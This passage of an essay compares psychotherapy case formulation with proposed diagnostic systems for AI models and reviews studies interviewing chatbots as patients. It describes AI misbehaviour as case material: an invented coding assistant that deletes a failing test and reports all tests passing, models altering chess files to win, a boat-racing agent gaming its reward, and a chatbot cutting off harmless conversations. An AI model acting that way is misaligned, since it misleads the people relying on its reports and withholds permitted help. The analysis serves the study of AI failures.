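Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of a single rater. With five raters, a single-rater reliability of 0.07 becomes 0.27 and 0.70 becomes 0.92, which match the lowest and highest figures that Persons, Mooney and Padesky reported for groups of five. Mumma and Smith found reliabilities of 0.33 to 0.63 for single raters and 0.83 to 0.94 for averages of ten. But most therapists formulate alone, so the single-rater figures are the relevant ones. Averaging also works only for ratings, because two different explanations of a cause can't be averaged,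 and it does not remove a mistake that all the raters share.

It is less clear whether training helps clinicians agree. Flinn and colleagues thought that training and experience probably improve agreement. Spencer extended their review to 32 studies and found no general link between training and agreement, because studies with and without training were among both the best and the worst results. When Kendjelic and Eells randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training, the trained clinicians wrote fuller and more precise formulations and more often proposed a mechanism, while the others tended to summarise the facts. Eells and colleagues also found that experts wrote better formulations than other therapists. But both studies measured the quality of the written formulations, not whether the clinicians had found the right cause.

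Fixed formats have not clearly helped either. Several studies gave clinicians a list of categories to choose from, and agreement still ranged from poor to excellent. Spencer suggests that simple layouts, such as the Five Ps without the presenting problem, may raise agreement, but only three studies support this. In one, clinicians' entries matched an expert formulation 22 per cent of the time. Another reported much higher figures, but these measured whether raters divided the finished texts into the same ideas, not whether the clinicians had proposed the same causes. So there is no good evidence that clinicians using the Five Ps will produce similar formulations.

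*Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (2019), by Sørbye and colleagues, reports better results from experienced clinicians who were asked to avoid technical terms, with an overall reliability above 0.70. Raters measured this by judging how similar two formulations were, when some pairs described the same patient and others described different patients. Plain language may well have helped. But two formulations of one patient can be more alike than formulations of different patients and still disagree about the cause. Agreement was again higher for description (0.82) than for inference (0.61).

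Clinicians may also agree because they share a stereotype. Caston and Martin tested this in 1993 with transcripts from the first five hours of one patient's psychoanalysis. Four psychoanalysts rated the patient after reading the transcripts, and four others did so without reading them. The four who had read them agreed more closely with one another than with the other four, so they had learned something specific to the patient. Few researchers have used this check, although it would suit AI investigations well. If investigators who never see the transcripts give the same explanation as those who do, their agreement reflects what they already believed about AI models.

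### Does formulation improve treatment?

Low agreement would matter less if therapy based on formulations worked better. But in an early trial, reported in *Tailor-made versus standardized therapy of phobic patients* (Schulte, Künzel and colleagues, 1992), a standard programme did better than treatment that therapists had designed for each patient. In *Tailor-Made and Standardized Therapy*, Schulte (1996) concluded that for some disorders a diagnosis is enough to choose the treatment, although the therapist must still adapt the techniques to the person. Phobias may be a hard test for formulation, because facing the feared object or situation helps most people with a phobia, whatever its origin.

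Later trials are more favourable to tailoring. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviewed 14 randomised trials that compared personalised with standard therapy. Eight favoured personalised therapy, though three did so only for some patients and one on only one of three measures. Five found no significant difference, and Schulte's trial favoured the standard treatment. Nine trials, with 5,134 patients, gave enough data to combine. The average advantage of personalised therapy was 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.14 without the two trials at high risk of bias. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.14 means a randomly chosen patient from the personalised group would do better than one from the standard group about 54 per cent of the time.

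Even a small advantage is worth having if it takes little effort to gain. Nye and colleagues calculate that with an effect size of 0.14, one patient in 12.7 would have a better outcome than under standard treatment. That is about 79 patients per thousand, though they state 127.

However, most of these trials did not test formulation. Only two of the 17 trials in the whole review, which also included comparisons with waiting lists and discussion groups, tailored therapy to a case formulation. The others used questionnaire scores, additional diagnoses, statistical models or similar information. In the four trials where therapists tailored the treatment to the individual, the average advantage over standard therapy was larger, at 0.37, but the results varied widely and the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.74. In two trials that matched patients to a type of therapy by informal judgement,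 the advantage was 0.06 and not statistically significant. Many patients also knew they were getting a "personalised" treatment, which may have raised their hopes and so improved their scores.

A written rule can improve treatment without any causal explanation. Physician's Weekly's *Stratified care led to better treatment outcomes but was also more expensive* covers a trial in which a formal rule decided how intensive a patient's first treatment should be. Depression improved reliably in 52.3 per cent of these patients, against 45.1 per cent of those given the usual stepped care. The difference was not significant among complex cases, where one might expect an individual approach to help most, but there were fewer of them. By contrast, Johansson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2012), in *Tailored vs. Standardized Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression and Comorbid Symptoms*, found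 that tailored treatment was better only for patients with more severe depression or several conditions.

Results in young people are similarly mixed. In the review by Li and colleagues, five of eight studies favoured personalised treatment for adolescents, though two of the five did so only in subgroups. Some recent trials let patients do the tailoring. *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care* (2026) describes a Swedish trial in which patients with anxiety chose their own parts of an internet course and improved more than those who took the standard version. Because the patients made the choices, this result is not evidence for the value of a clinician's account of what caused the anxiety.

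Trials without a comparison group can make formulation look far more effective. *Personalizing cognitive processing therapy with a case formulation approach* (2024) reports that 23 patients improved by between 1.10 and 1.92 standard deviations when therapists added formulation to a standard treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The standard treatment is effective on its own, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the formulation.

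Formulation could even do harm if it comes at the wrong time. Spencer re-analysed a trial of therapy for people with psychosis who were not taking antipsychotic drugs. The results tentatively suggested that patients benefited less when therapists explored the childhood origins of the problem early on. Therapists did not choose these patients at random, so the finding needs to be tested in a randomised trial. It suggests that explaining what keeps the problem going may be the safer place to start.

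### Why a wrong formulation can persuade

Clinicians tend to interpret new information in light of their first impression and to prefer explanations that come easily to mind. Flinn and colleagues suggest that these habits help explain why clinicians disagree about causes. They also note that some patients will go along with any credible account, so a patient's acceptance is weak evidence that the account is correct. Philip Seitz saw a similar problem in 1966. Six psychoanalysts had spent three years trying to reach the same formulations and had rarely succeeded, which he blamed on their complex inferences and their reliance on unchecked intuitions.

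Detail makes a formulation more convincing but less likely to be entirely true. If a formulation makes five independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

A formulation that only explains the past is also easy to adjust to fit whatever happened. In Owen's case of the asylum seeker, a clinician who blames torture for the man's low mood has to explain why it began six months after he arrived. The clinician might say that the memories returned once the man felt safe. If the low mood had begun on arrival, the clinician could have said that torture had left him unable to cope with the move. Since torture can be made to explain either timing, the actual timing is only weak evidence that torture was the cause.

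The psychologist Gillian Butler, whom Flinn and colleagues quote, calls formulations "theory-based guesses" and argues that different ones may be equally valuable. This is reasonable while they remain guesses, and two formulations may each identify part of the cause. But if one leads a therapist to treat the man's drinking and another to treat his memories, the therapist needs some way to choose between them, because the choice affects the patient.

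One way to test a case formulation is to compare it and a rival formulation with new observations of the same patient. Mumma and Mooney did this in 2007 with formulations by a novice and an expert. The two formulations agreed moderately to strongly, but the expert's explained the patient's distress substantially better. Another way is to predict the effect of each part of the treatment. In a case described in *Why Does Therapy Work?* (2020), a patient answered questions about symptoms four times a day for about 30 days before therapy and then during it. Researchers could use the answers to check whether each part of the therapy changed the symptoms it targeted, such as whether restlessness fell after mindfulness training.

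### What makes a formulation testable

A testable formulation names each cause, predicts what will happen if that cause changes, and states which observation would count against it. An invented set of entries for the asylum seeker could look like this:

| Named cause | Predicted effect | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily drinking keeps his mood low | His mood improves within six weeks of stopping | He stops for six weeks and his mood is no better |
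| Poor sleep impairs his concentration | His concentration improves after treatment for insomnia | He sleeps well for a month and still cannot concentrate |
| Lack of work keeps his mood low | His mood is better in weeks when he does voluntary work | His mood is the same in weeks with and without it |

The clinician should write the entries before treatment begins, with a time limit and a measure for each, because otherwise any later improvement can count as success. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the man stops drinking and starts voluntary work in the same week and his mood improves, the clinician can't tell which change mattered. He might also have recovered anyway, so the evidence that the voluntary work helped would be stronger if his mood fell when the work stopped and rose again when it resumed.

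The formulation of the coding assistant needs the same entries. Its proposed cause is training tasks that rewarded the assistant when the tests passed, without checking whether any had been deleted. If that is right, a version trained on corrected tasks should delete far fewer tests, including in unrelated projects and under loosely worded instructions. If it deletes as many as a version trained on the old tasks, the investigators should give up that explanation, even if it fitted the original transcript well.

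## What clinical systems exist for AI models, and have they been tested?

Researchers have published at least three clinical systems for AI models since 2025. Two are catalogues of disorders modelled on psychiatric manuals, and the third is a format for case reports with its own classification. Together the systems name almost a hundred conditions, but the researchers have published only one small study of whether raters agree on the labels. Only one of the experiments behind the conditions meets its designer's own standard for a controlled test.

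In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed that engineers treat harmful AI behaviour as a psychological disorder. One of their examples is a program that learns by trial and error and keeps collecting an easy reward at the expense of its long-term goal, which they compare to addiction. They wanted engineers to detect odd behaviour by its statistical deviation from the norm and then classify it using a catalogue like the DSM, but they left that catalogue for others to compile. Treatment would mean retraining the program in a controlled setting or adjusting its reward signals from outside, as a drug might. In *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, Schulz and Dayan (2020) asked whether computational psychiatry, which explains mental illness through the computational problems a brain has to solve, could also reveal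 flaws in artificial systems, for instance in how they adapt to their environment or rely on rules of thumb.

### Psychopathia Machinalis

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) describe 32 dysfunctions. They began with failures that already had names, such as hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods fluently, and reward hacking, in which it earns a reward without doing the task. They collected reports of odd behaviour from AI laboratories, preprints, blogs and journalists, looked for recurring patterns, and arranged these by analogy with human psychopathology. To count as a dysfunction, a pattern had to persist, cause significant impairment and have a plausible, distinct cause.

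The dysfunctions fall into seven groups, ranging from failures of knowledge and reasoning to failures of values. Watson and Hessami call hallucination Synthetic Confabulation, and getting stuck in pointless loops of reasoning Obsessive-Computational Disorder. Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which a system discards human constraints as obsolete, is at the values end of the range. They call the framework partly speculative and stress that the psychiatric language is a metaphor.

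To diagnose a case, an auditor works through a checklist of questions for each group and chooses a provisional label, which should then suggest a remedy. But Watson and Hessami sort cases by visible behaviour, and one behaviour can have several causes. They write that a hidden trigger planted by an attacker might produce Personality Inversion, in which a helpful model turns into its malicious opposite. They also offered raters this label for a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak, in which the user's prompt brings out the malicious character. A developer can't tell from the label alone whether to remove a planted trigger from the weights or make the model more resistant to such prompts.

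Watson and Hessami tested whether people agree on the labels. They asked 12 colleagues, a quarter of whom called themselves experts, to read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and pick the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, the raters chose the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time, and kappa for one pair of experts was 0.70.

The 12 raters matched the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time, much more than chance would predict. If they had all guessed, they would still have matched it about 48 per cent of the time, because the most popular answer is identified only after the guesses are counted. A rough kappa-style correction for this gives about 0.69. The expert figure covers only one of the three possible pairs of experts.

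A bigger problem is that many of the descriptions gave away the answer, so raters could match phrases without making a diagnosis. One described an AI system "expressing fear of deletion", and the options included a disorder defined as "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Another described a faulty sorting routine and added that the bug indicated conflict between internal subagents, which was also the definition of one of the options.

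The raters also could not reject all three labels, though for some incidents that would have been the right answer. One incident was caused by a fault in the software that stored ChatGPT users' data, and another by a trading firm's faulty code in 2012. A third involved the unusual behaviour of a human, an engineer who founded a church to worship AI. A harder test would give raters the original logs, all 32 labels and the option of choosing no disorder.

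### DSA-1

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (Kato, Komura and colleagues, 2025) proposes a whole clinical service for AI, including routine health checks. Its manual, DSA-1 (*Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders*), lists 45 disorders in nine chapters. Kato and colleagues reviewed incident databases, research papers and media reports, and grouped failures that seemed to share symptoms or causes. They acknowledge that they wrote the manual over several drafts with help from language models and curated it by hand, without a process for reaching expert consensus. They also expect it to be biased towards prominent incidents reported in English.

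In DSA-1's *Diagnostic Flowcharts and Decision Trees*, an investigator diagnoses a case by following a flowchart. For disorders of input and perception, the investigator first checks whether the output is abnormal, then whether slight noise or a hostile prompt distorts it badly. If so, the diagnosis is Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder. If not, the investigator checks whether the system takes figures of speech literally, then whether it fails to combine text with images, and so on. A system with two of these faults receives only the diagnosis that comes first in the flowchart. Clinicians also work in a fixed order, but the order in the DSM handbook has reasons behind it.

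Kato and colleagues say they have not yet systematically worked out which competing conditions an investigator should consider for each disorder. DSA-1 therefore lacks much of what makes differential diagnosis useful. They suggest that expert panels agree on minimum criteria, test them on shared cases and measure agreement with kappa, but they report no such trial.

### Can a cause be read off an output?

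DSA-1's *Case Studies* include a summer reading list, printed in the *Chicago Sun-Times* in 2025, that attributed nonexistent novels to real authors, including *Nightshade Market* to Min Jin Lee. The accompanying material cited a fictitious food anthropologist at Cornell University. The diagnosis is "retrieval-gap hallucination", one of three subtypes in DSA-1's *Chapter C*, each with an assumed cause and a treatment. The last column of the table below adds a rerun that could help to tell the subtypes apart.

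| Subtype | Assumed cause | Treatment in DSA-1 | Rerun that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval gap | The model lacks the facts and fills the gap with plausible text | Connect the model to a search system | Inventions stop when the prompt supplies the authors' real titles |
| Compression loss | The model distorts facts while condensing a long input | Add memory modules | Inventions stop when the same input is much shorter |
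| Style | The model puts entertainment before accuracy | Ask for accuracy in the prompt | Inventions stop when the prompt asks for a plain list |

Nobody could do these reruns on the original case because the entry lists the prompt as unknown. The stated reason for the diagnosis is that the article presented invented information as fact and linked it to real people, but all three subtypes would produce that. The prompt might have asked for a lively magazine feature, included pages of notes, or requested sample text that an editor forgot to replace.

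The other case with this diagnosis raises the same difficulty. A man asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children. The reply also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The entry doesn't record whether these true details came from training, a web search or earlier messages, though each source would suggest a different account of how the false story arose. The diagnosis rests on how detailed and credible the false story was, which is evidence of harm but not of a gap in retrieval.

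"Retrieval gap" may well be the right explanation for both cases, because language models often invent plausible details when they lack the facts. But that general tendency only gives the explanation a prior probability. The investigators found nothing in either case to raise it, so treating the label as the cause is reification.

Another case in DSA-1 has much better evidence about the cause than either of the ChatGPT cases. An image classifier recognised a photograph of a cat. Researchers then added noise too faint for a person to see, and the classifier labelled the picture "guacamole" with high confidence. Nothing else had changed, so the noise triggered the error. It is still unclear why the classifier was so easily misled.

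### M-CARE and its thirteen sections

Jeong, the physician and engineer who argued in *Model Medicine* for treating misbehaving models as patients, has gone furthest in adapting clinical practice. Jeong planned a field with 15 branches, from model anatomy to public health, but most exist only in outline. The branch closest to a clinician's daily work is a standard case report. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) bases this report on CARE, a checklist for medical case reports, and applies the format to 20 cases.

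The report has 13 sections. The right-hand column below fills them in for the invented case of the coding assistant that deleted a failing test.

| Section | What the investigator records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Model, version, instructions and means of access | The assistant's exact version and full system prompt |
| 2. Presenting concern | What someone noticed, without interpretation | It deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed |
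| 3. Clinical summary | The events in order | Three failed repairs, the deletion, then the report |
| 4. Observation context | How the data arose, and the level of evidence | One uncontrolled session, level 1 |
| 5. Model history | Earlier cases in the same model or family | Two deletions by the previous version |
| 6. Examination findings | Default tendencies, measured behaviour, effect of instructions, causal pathway | Deletion rates with and without the request to "clean up" |
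| 7. Diagnostic formulation | The proposed condition and its criteria | A trained habit of satisfying the check |
| 8. Differential diagnosis | Other explanations | Misreading, belief that the task is a simulation, concealment |
| 9. Axis assessment | Ratings on four axes | A habit in the weights, amplified by a loose request |
| 10. Treatment considerations | Changes to the instructions or the weights | Correct the training tasks |
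| 11. Model perspective | The model's own account | It replies that the test looked outdated |
| 12. Prognosis | The likely course | Deletions will recur in other projects |
| 13. Follow-up plan | The next observations or experiments | Compare versions trained on the old and the corrected tasks |

This form is better than the Five Ps in one respect, because it has places for rival explanations and the next test. It also separates what someone saw from what the investigator thinks it means. But an investigator can complete all 13 sections without naming a result that would count against the diagnosis.

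The four axes in section 9 come from a simple model of where behaviour originates. Jeong calls the weights the Core, and the instructions and surroundings the Shell. The first axis covers what the model does by default, and the second covers what its instructions tell it to be. The third, which Jeong considers the most informative, is the investigator's judgement of whether the instructions reinforce the default, oppose it or are unrelated to it. The fourth covers context, such as accumulated memory, hardware and the type of task. Jeong borrowed the layout from the DSM, which used several axes from 1980 until DSM-5.

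The third axis depends on knowing the default, which is difficult to observe. A company's product normally runs with a system prompt that outsiders can't remove. Even without one, a model needs some text to respond to, and that text may affect what it does. An investigator can therefore measure how a model behaves under sparse instructions, but not the behaviour that comes from its weights alone.

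### The evidence behind the 20 cases

Jeong grades every case by the strength of its evidence, which makes the weaknesses easy to find.

| Level | Evidence required | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-report, unverified report or uncontrolled observation | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | Controlled experiment that changes one variable, repeated by the same group | 1 |
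| 4 | The same, repeated by an independent group | 0 |

All eight level-1 cases come from one agent, Hazel_OC, which posted analyses of its own behaviour over about 30 days on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In one case, the agent counted 312 instructions from its human partner and rated 76 of them as ambiguous. It asked no clarifying questions and judged that it had carried out 54 per cent of the ambiguous ones correctly. About a fifth of its wrong guesses led to rework, which took 136 minutes of its own time and 51 of its partner's. It estimated that asking would have taken 35 minutes.

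Jeong named this Clarification Aversion Syndrome and attributed it to training on human feedback, which supposedly taught the model that asking questions looks incompetent. The agent itself had offered this explanation, but an agent can't observe its own training, and Jeong reports no comparison with a model trained differently. Jeong also acknowledges that it is unclear how much a human helped design the agent's self-observations.

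A short trial of a treatment gave some evidence that the problem was real and curable. After the agent received an instruction to seek clarification, it needed no rework for ten days. By its own figures, it had previously needed rework about seven times a month, or two to three times in ten days. If such incidents occur at random, ten days without any would happen about one time in twelve even without treatment. A longer trial, or one that switched the instruction on and off, would have been more convincing.

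Jeong sorts the cases into five categories meant to reflect causes instead of symptoms. One case belongs to two categories, so the columns add up to 21 and 9.

| Category | Cases | From Hazel_OC | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts of training on human feedback | 7 | 5 | An agent promises to do 94 per cent of tasks and does 31 per cent |
| Instructions that override the default | 4 | 1 | A model told to be a merchant ignores 540 signals that contradict the role |
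| Context and memory | 2 | 2 | An agent stays confident as its grasp of the conversation degrades |
| Identity and plasticity | 3 | 0 | A Llama model behaves quite differently in English and Korean |
| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | 5 | 1 | Two models told to win at chess alter the game's files |

Because so many of the cases come from one agent, it's hard to tell a syndrome from that agent's quirks. Jeong concedes that four of the conditions may be aspects of a single profile. The same figure, a half-life of 4.7 turns after which the agent's confidence was no longer well founded, appears as evidence for both Context Anosognosia and Calibration Decay. Finding one agent with only the first condition and another with only the second would be good evidence that they are separate.

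The last category does not group cases by cause. Some of its entries are lessons for investigators, such as the finding that GPT-4o-mini looked healthy or unwell depending on whether researchers counted its actions or read what it wrote. It also contains the chess case, in which the models found a way to win that nobody had intended. The coding assistant's deleted test resembles the chess case, but an investigator who attributed it to the reward for finishing tasks could just as well put it in the first category, which points towards a different remedy.

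### The featured experiment

The one level-3 case tested whether instructions can reverse a model's default behaviour. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each earned three points if both cooperated and one point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned five points and the cooperator none. After every round, the match had an 85 per cent chance of continuing.

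The copies played ten matches with no competitive instructions. In another ten, Jeong told one player to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and told the other never to lose and to defend carefully. Neither instruction mentioned defecting. With the instructions, cooperation fell from about 95 per cent to about 20 per cent. The aggressive player won six matches instead of one, but both players usually earned less than if they had cooperated.

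Ten matches is a small sample, but the change is too large to attribute to chance. Its cause is less clear. Both players received new instructions, and in a repeated game one player's defection provokes the other's, so the design can't separate the effect of each instruction. When Jeong gave the aggressive instruction to Haiku alone and paired it with an uninstructed Claude Sonnet, the models cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56. Sonnet never defected first. The effect looks weaker with only one instructed player, though the opponent was also a different model. A condition with neutral instructions of similar length would show whether the competitive wording mattered or any added persona would have changed how the models played.

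Jeong also found that the cooperative default varies between models. Two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round without instructions. In matches between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both players cooperated in only 53 per cent of rounds. Jeong had suspected that training on human feedback produced the cooperation, but concluded that it cannot be the only source and that the causes remain unclear. He plans to compare versions of the same model from before and after training on human feedback. The conditions attributed to human feedback in his first category need the same comparison.

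### An index that changes the order

Jeong repeated the exercise with four other games and scored each from 0 to 1 for how strongly instructions changed the play. Poker scored 0.65, an average over several measures. The table shows the other four, and its last column divides each difference by its starting value.

| Game and measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Difference | Published index | Difference ÷ starting value |
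|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: rate of cooperation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Avalon: how late the traitor first sabotages a quest | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Codenames: share of clues linking three or more words | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Chess: share of games drawn | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The differences for Avalon, Codenames and chess are almost the same, but their published scores are 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. Jeong describes these scores only as "rescaled". Dividing the difference by the starting value reproduces the Avalon score, but gives 0.41 for Codenames and 0.43 for chess. By that calculation, chess is roughly level with Codenames instead of far behind in last place.

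Jeong warns that the scores from different games are not on a common scale and should be read only as a ranking. Jeong calls that ranking robust, but the published differences do not support this. The model still played the Sicilian Defence when asked to avoid it, which is other evidence that instructions had little effect on chess. But in that case, an index based on the choice of opening would have been a better measure than one based on draws.

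Jeong generalizes from this ranking that instructions have less influence when a game offers more possible moves, when the model knows the game well, and when the instructions concern long-term plans instead of the next move. Jeong added the third factor after poker scored higher than Avalon despite offering more moves. Three factors can explain almost any order of five games, so testing the principle would require predicting the result for a new game, with the measure and the scoring rule fixed in advance.

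### Do raters agree on AI failures?

Of the three systems, only *Psychopathia Machinalis* reports a figure for agreement. One research group documented all 20 M-CARE cases, and Jeong reports no test in which a second investigator diagnosed them independently. He also credits two instances of Claude with substantial work on the experiments and analysis, much of which concerned Claude models. Jeong says replication by other groups is essential.

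Researchers who study failures in teams of AI agents have made more progress on getting annotators to agree, and they use plainer labels. MAST, a widely used scheme that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 types of failure, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, in three groups. Three annotators independently labelled 15 records of failed tasks and reached a kappa of 0.88, higher than for any diagnosis in the DSM-5 trials.

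The comparison favours MAST because its annotators all read the same records, like psychiatrists rating the same recording. Many of its labels also describe what happened without explaining why. Therapists likewise agree well on a client's visible problems but poorly on the beliefs behind them. Even good descriptive labels may not cover new cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) easily matched two of three failures to MAST, but the third, in which agents drifted towards a midpoint to reach consensus, fitted no single entry.

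Other studies report unanimous labels that are weak evidence of reliability. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts divided up the records of failed tasks, and each named the agent and the step responsible. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a similar procedure, designed to end in unanimous labels. Discussion may well correct mistakes, and it gives developers of automated tools a single target. But it doesn't measure how often the experts would have agreed if they had labelled the same records separately.

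Investigators increasingly use language models as raters, and these can disagree too. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models received the same final answers and definitions of failure but disagreed about the detailed causes. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the models didn't see the steps that led to the answers.

When models agree, they may share a mistake. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked four models to judge which requirements an automated checker could verify. Pairwise agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. On rules written for AI agents, agreement partly recovered, but the models tended to make the same error, overstating what a checker could do. When all four said a checker could verify a requirement, they were right 83 per cent of the time, down from 97 to 99 per cent on clear cases. The paper compares this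 with psychiatry, where explicit criteria improved agreement without establishing that the categories were valid.

### What is easier and harder than in psychiatry

Unlike psychiatrists, investigators of AI models can have two teams examine exact copies of the same subject, each starting from the same point, so neither team's questions affect what the other finds. In the DSM-5 trials, a patient might have changed between interviews or tired of answering. If two teams examining the same model reach different diagnoses, the difference must come from their methods, their reasoning or chance variation in the model's replies. None of the three clinical systems has yet been tested this way.

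The team can also repeat an episode until chance variation matters little, though rare behaviour requires many runs. If a model deletes a test in one run out of a hundred, an investigator who reruns the episode 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no deletion, and needs about 300 reruns to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Thousands of runs can establish what one model does, but they are still observations of a single patient, and a claim about a syndrome requires different models.

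A model's developers also have a record of its training, and can test a suspected cause by training another version with one thing changed. A psychiatrist who suspects that childhood neglect caused a patient's depression can't run an equivalent test. Outside investigators usually lack both the training record and the means to retrain a commercial model, so the causes proposed in a public case report will often remain guesses.

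AI models are harder to follow over time than psychiatric patients, because a company can replace a model overnight under the same product name. The two hallucination cases in DSA-1 identify the patient only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in Jeong's atlas within days of releasing it. A manual's expectations of what models can do also go out of date quickly. DSA-1 describes rigorous mathematical proof as beyond current models, which is no longer true.

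Small changes in wording can also change the apparent diagnosis. In a survival simulation that Jeong describes, a Mistral model survived 95 per cent of the time with one assigned persona and 15 per cent with another. Haiku barely responded to personas in that simulation, which Jeong recorded as a condition called Double Robustness. Yet Haiku also switched from cooperation to defection after a few words of instruction. Jeong's explanation is that Haiku resists instructions in complex settings and yields when it has only two choices. That may be right, but "robust" would then describe Haiku's behaviour in one kind of test rather than a general trait. One prompt is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis, and a careful investigator would vary the wording before making one.

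### Who decides what counts as a disorder?

To call a behaviour a disorder, someone has to say what the model should have done. Behzadan and colleagues took four signs of abnormality from psychology: deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger. Distress is hard to apply, since nobody knows whether models feel any. Looking for deviance from the statistical norm misses faults that every model shares, such as hallucination at the time these manuals appeared. Dysfunction implies a proper function, but a model's function depends on what people want from it, and the developer, the company that deploys the model and the user may want different things.

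Watson and Hessami measure disorders against "normative machine coherence", meaning that a system reliably keeps to its intended operation, goals and ethical constraints. They don't settle whose intentions count. In one incident in their study, Microsoft's Bing chatbot cut off long conversations with a fixed sentence, even after harmless questions. The options for raters included Bunkering Laconia, a disorder of withdrawal. But by Watson and Hessami's description, safety limits triggered the refusals, so the chatbot was doing what its developer intended, even though it annoyed users.

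Jeong's featured condition has a similar problem. The aggressive copy of Haiku was told to win, and it won more often. Jeong calls the effect iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment, because the two players together earned fewer points. This counts as harm only if the joint score matters more than the instruction. A company using the model to negotiate against a rival might instead consider a model defective if it kept cooperating.

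The problem is worse when agents act for different people, because raters could agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it failed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revises MAST for such cases and notes that the same act can be loyal to one party and a failure towards another. For example, a buyer's agent serves the buyer well by not telling the seller's agent the most the buyer will pay. Two agents working for the same company would usually be at fault if they hid the same information from each other.

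Training adds another possible norm. Both catalogues include a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. DSA-1 diagnoses this as Goal Misalignment Disorder. Watson and Hessami gave their raters a choice of excessive niceness, inventing new goals or pursuing the opposite of its goals, and none of these fits well. The program maximised the score its designers had given it, but that score did not express what they wanted. Whether this is called a disorder of the program or a mistake by the designers, the repair is to change the reward and train again.

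An M-CARE report records what someone noticed, but not whose expectation the model broke. Adding a field for this would reveal some disagreements about what the model should do before they were diagnosed as faults in the model. In the case of the deleted test, the programmer wanted software that rounds prices correctly, but the company that runs the assistant might have told it, in a system prompt the programmer never saw, to remove any test that blocks a release. The assistant would then have been following the company's instructions, and retraining it would not fix the system prompt.

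## What can be learned by interviewing a model as a patient?

Much of what a psychiatrist knows about a case comes from the patient's own account. Interviewing a model also produces an account, often a fluent one, but that account can change completely with the interviewer's manner. Some self-reports track real changes in a model, so they are worth collecting if someone checks them by other means.

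### Three chatbots in therapy

For *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist and asked questions from a published list for human clients, on topics such as early experiences, relationships and failure. The therapist promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" and followed up on its answers. No prompt suggested that training had been traumatic.

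The models came up with that story themselves. Gemini compared pretraining to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and called human feedback its "strict parents". Grok said fine-tuning had left it with a lingering vigilance, and ChatGPT described guilt about refusing requests. Claude declined the role of patient, said it had no feelings, and redirected the concern to the user.

The models then stayed in the client role and answered a long series of psychiatric questionnaires. The researchers adapted the wording slightly, for example by changing "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". One questionnaire was the GAD-7, which has seven questions about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. When the questions came one at a time, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 and ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode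 scored 12. When the whole questionnaire came at once, Gemini rose to 19 and ChatGPT fell to 0. On a questionnaire about worry, the same change lowered ChatGPT's score from the maximum of 80 to the minimum of 16. ChatGPT often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, as a person trying to look well might.

Gemini Pro also scored 72 out of 72 for trauma-related shame in one format. Khadangi and colleagues use the human thresholds only to describe where a model's answers fall, and they do not treat any of these scores as diagnoses.

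### How much the therapist's manner matters

In another experiment, the researchers kept the questions and the GAD-7 the same and changed only the interviewer's style, running 25 sessions in each style.

| Interviewer's style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and reassuring | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
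| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the GAD-7 correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test cannot explain the difference. If a warm interviewer and a neutral one each assessed the same 100 copies of a model, with a cut-off of 10, then at these rates the warm interviewer would find anxiety in 80 copies and the neutral one in none. They would agree on 20 per cent of the copies, the same as expected by chance, so kappa would be 0.

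Without other evidence of anxiety, nobody can tell which interviewer's score was accurate. The neutral interviewer may have missed distress, since people may also disclose more to a sympathetic listener. In a separate experiment, however, Gemini talked far less about themes such as punishment, shame and constraint with a warm interviewer than with a neutral one.

### Role-play, borrowed text or a stable self-description

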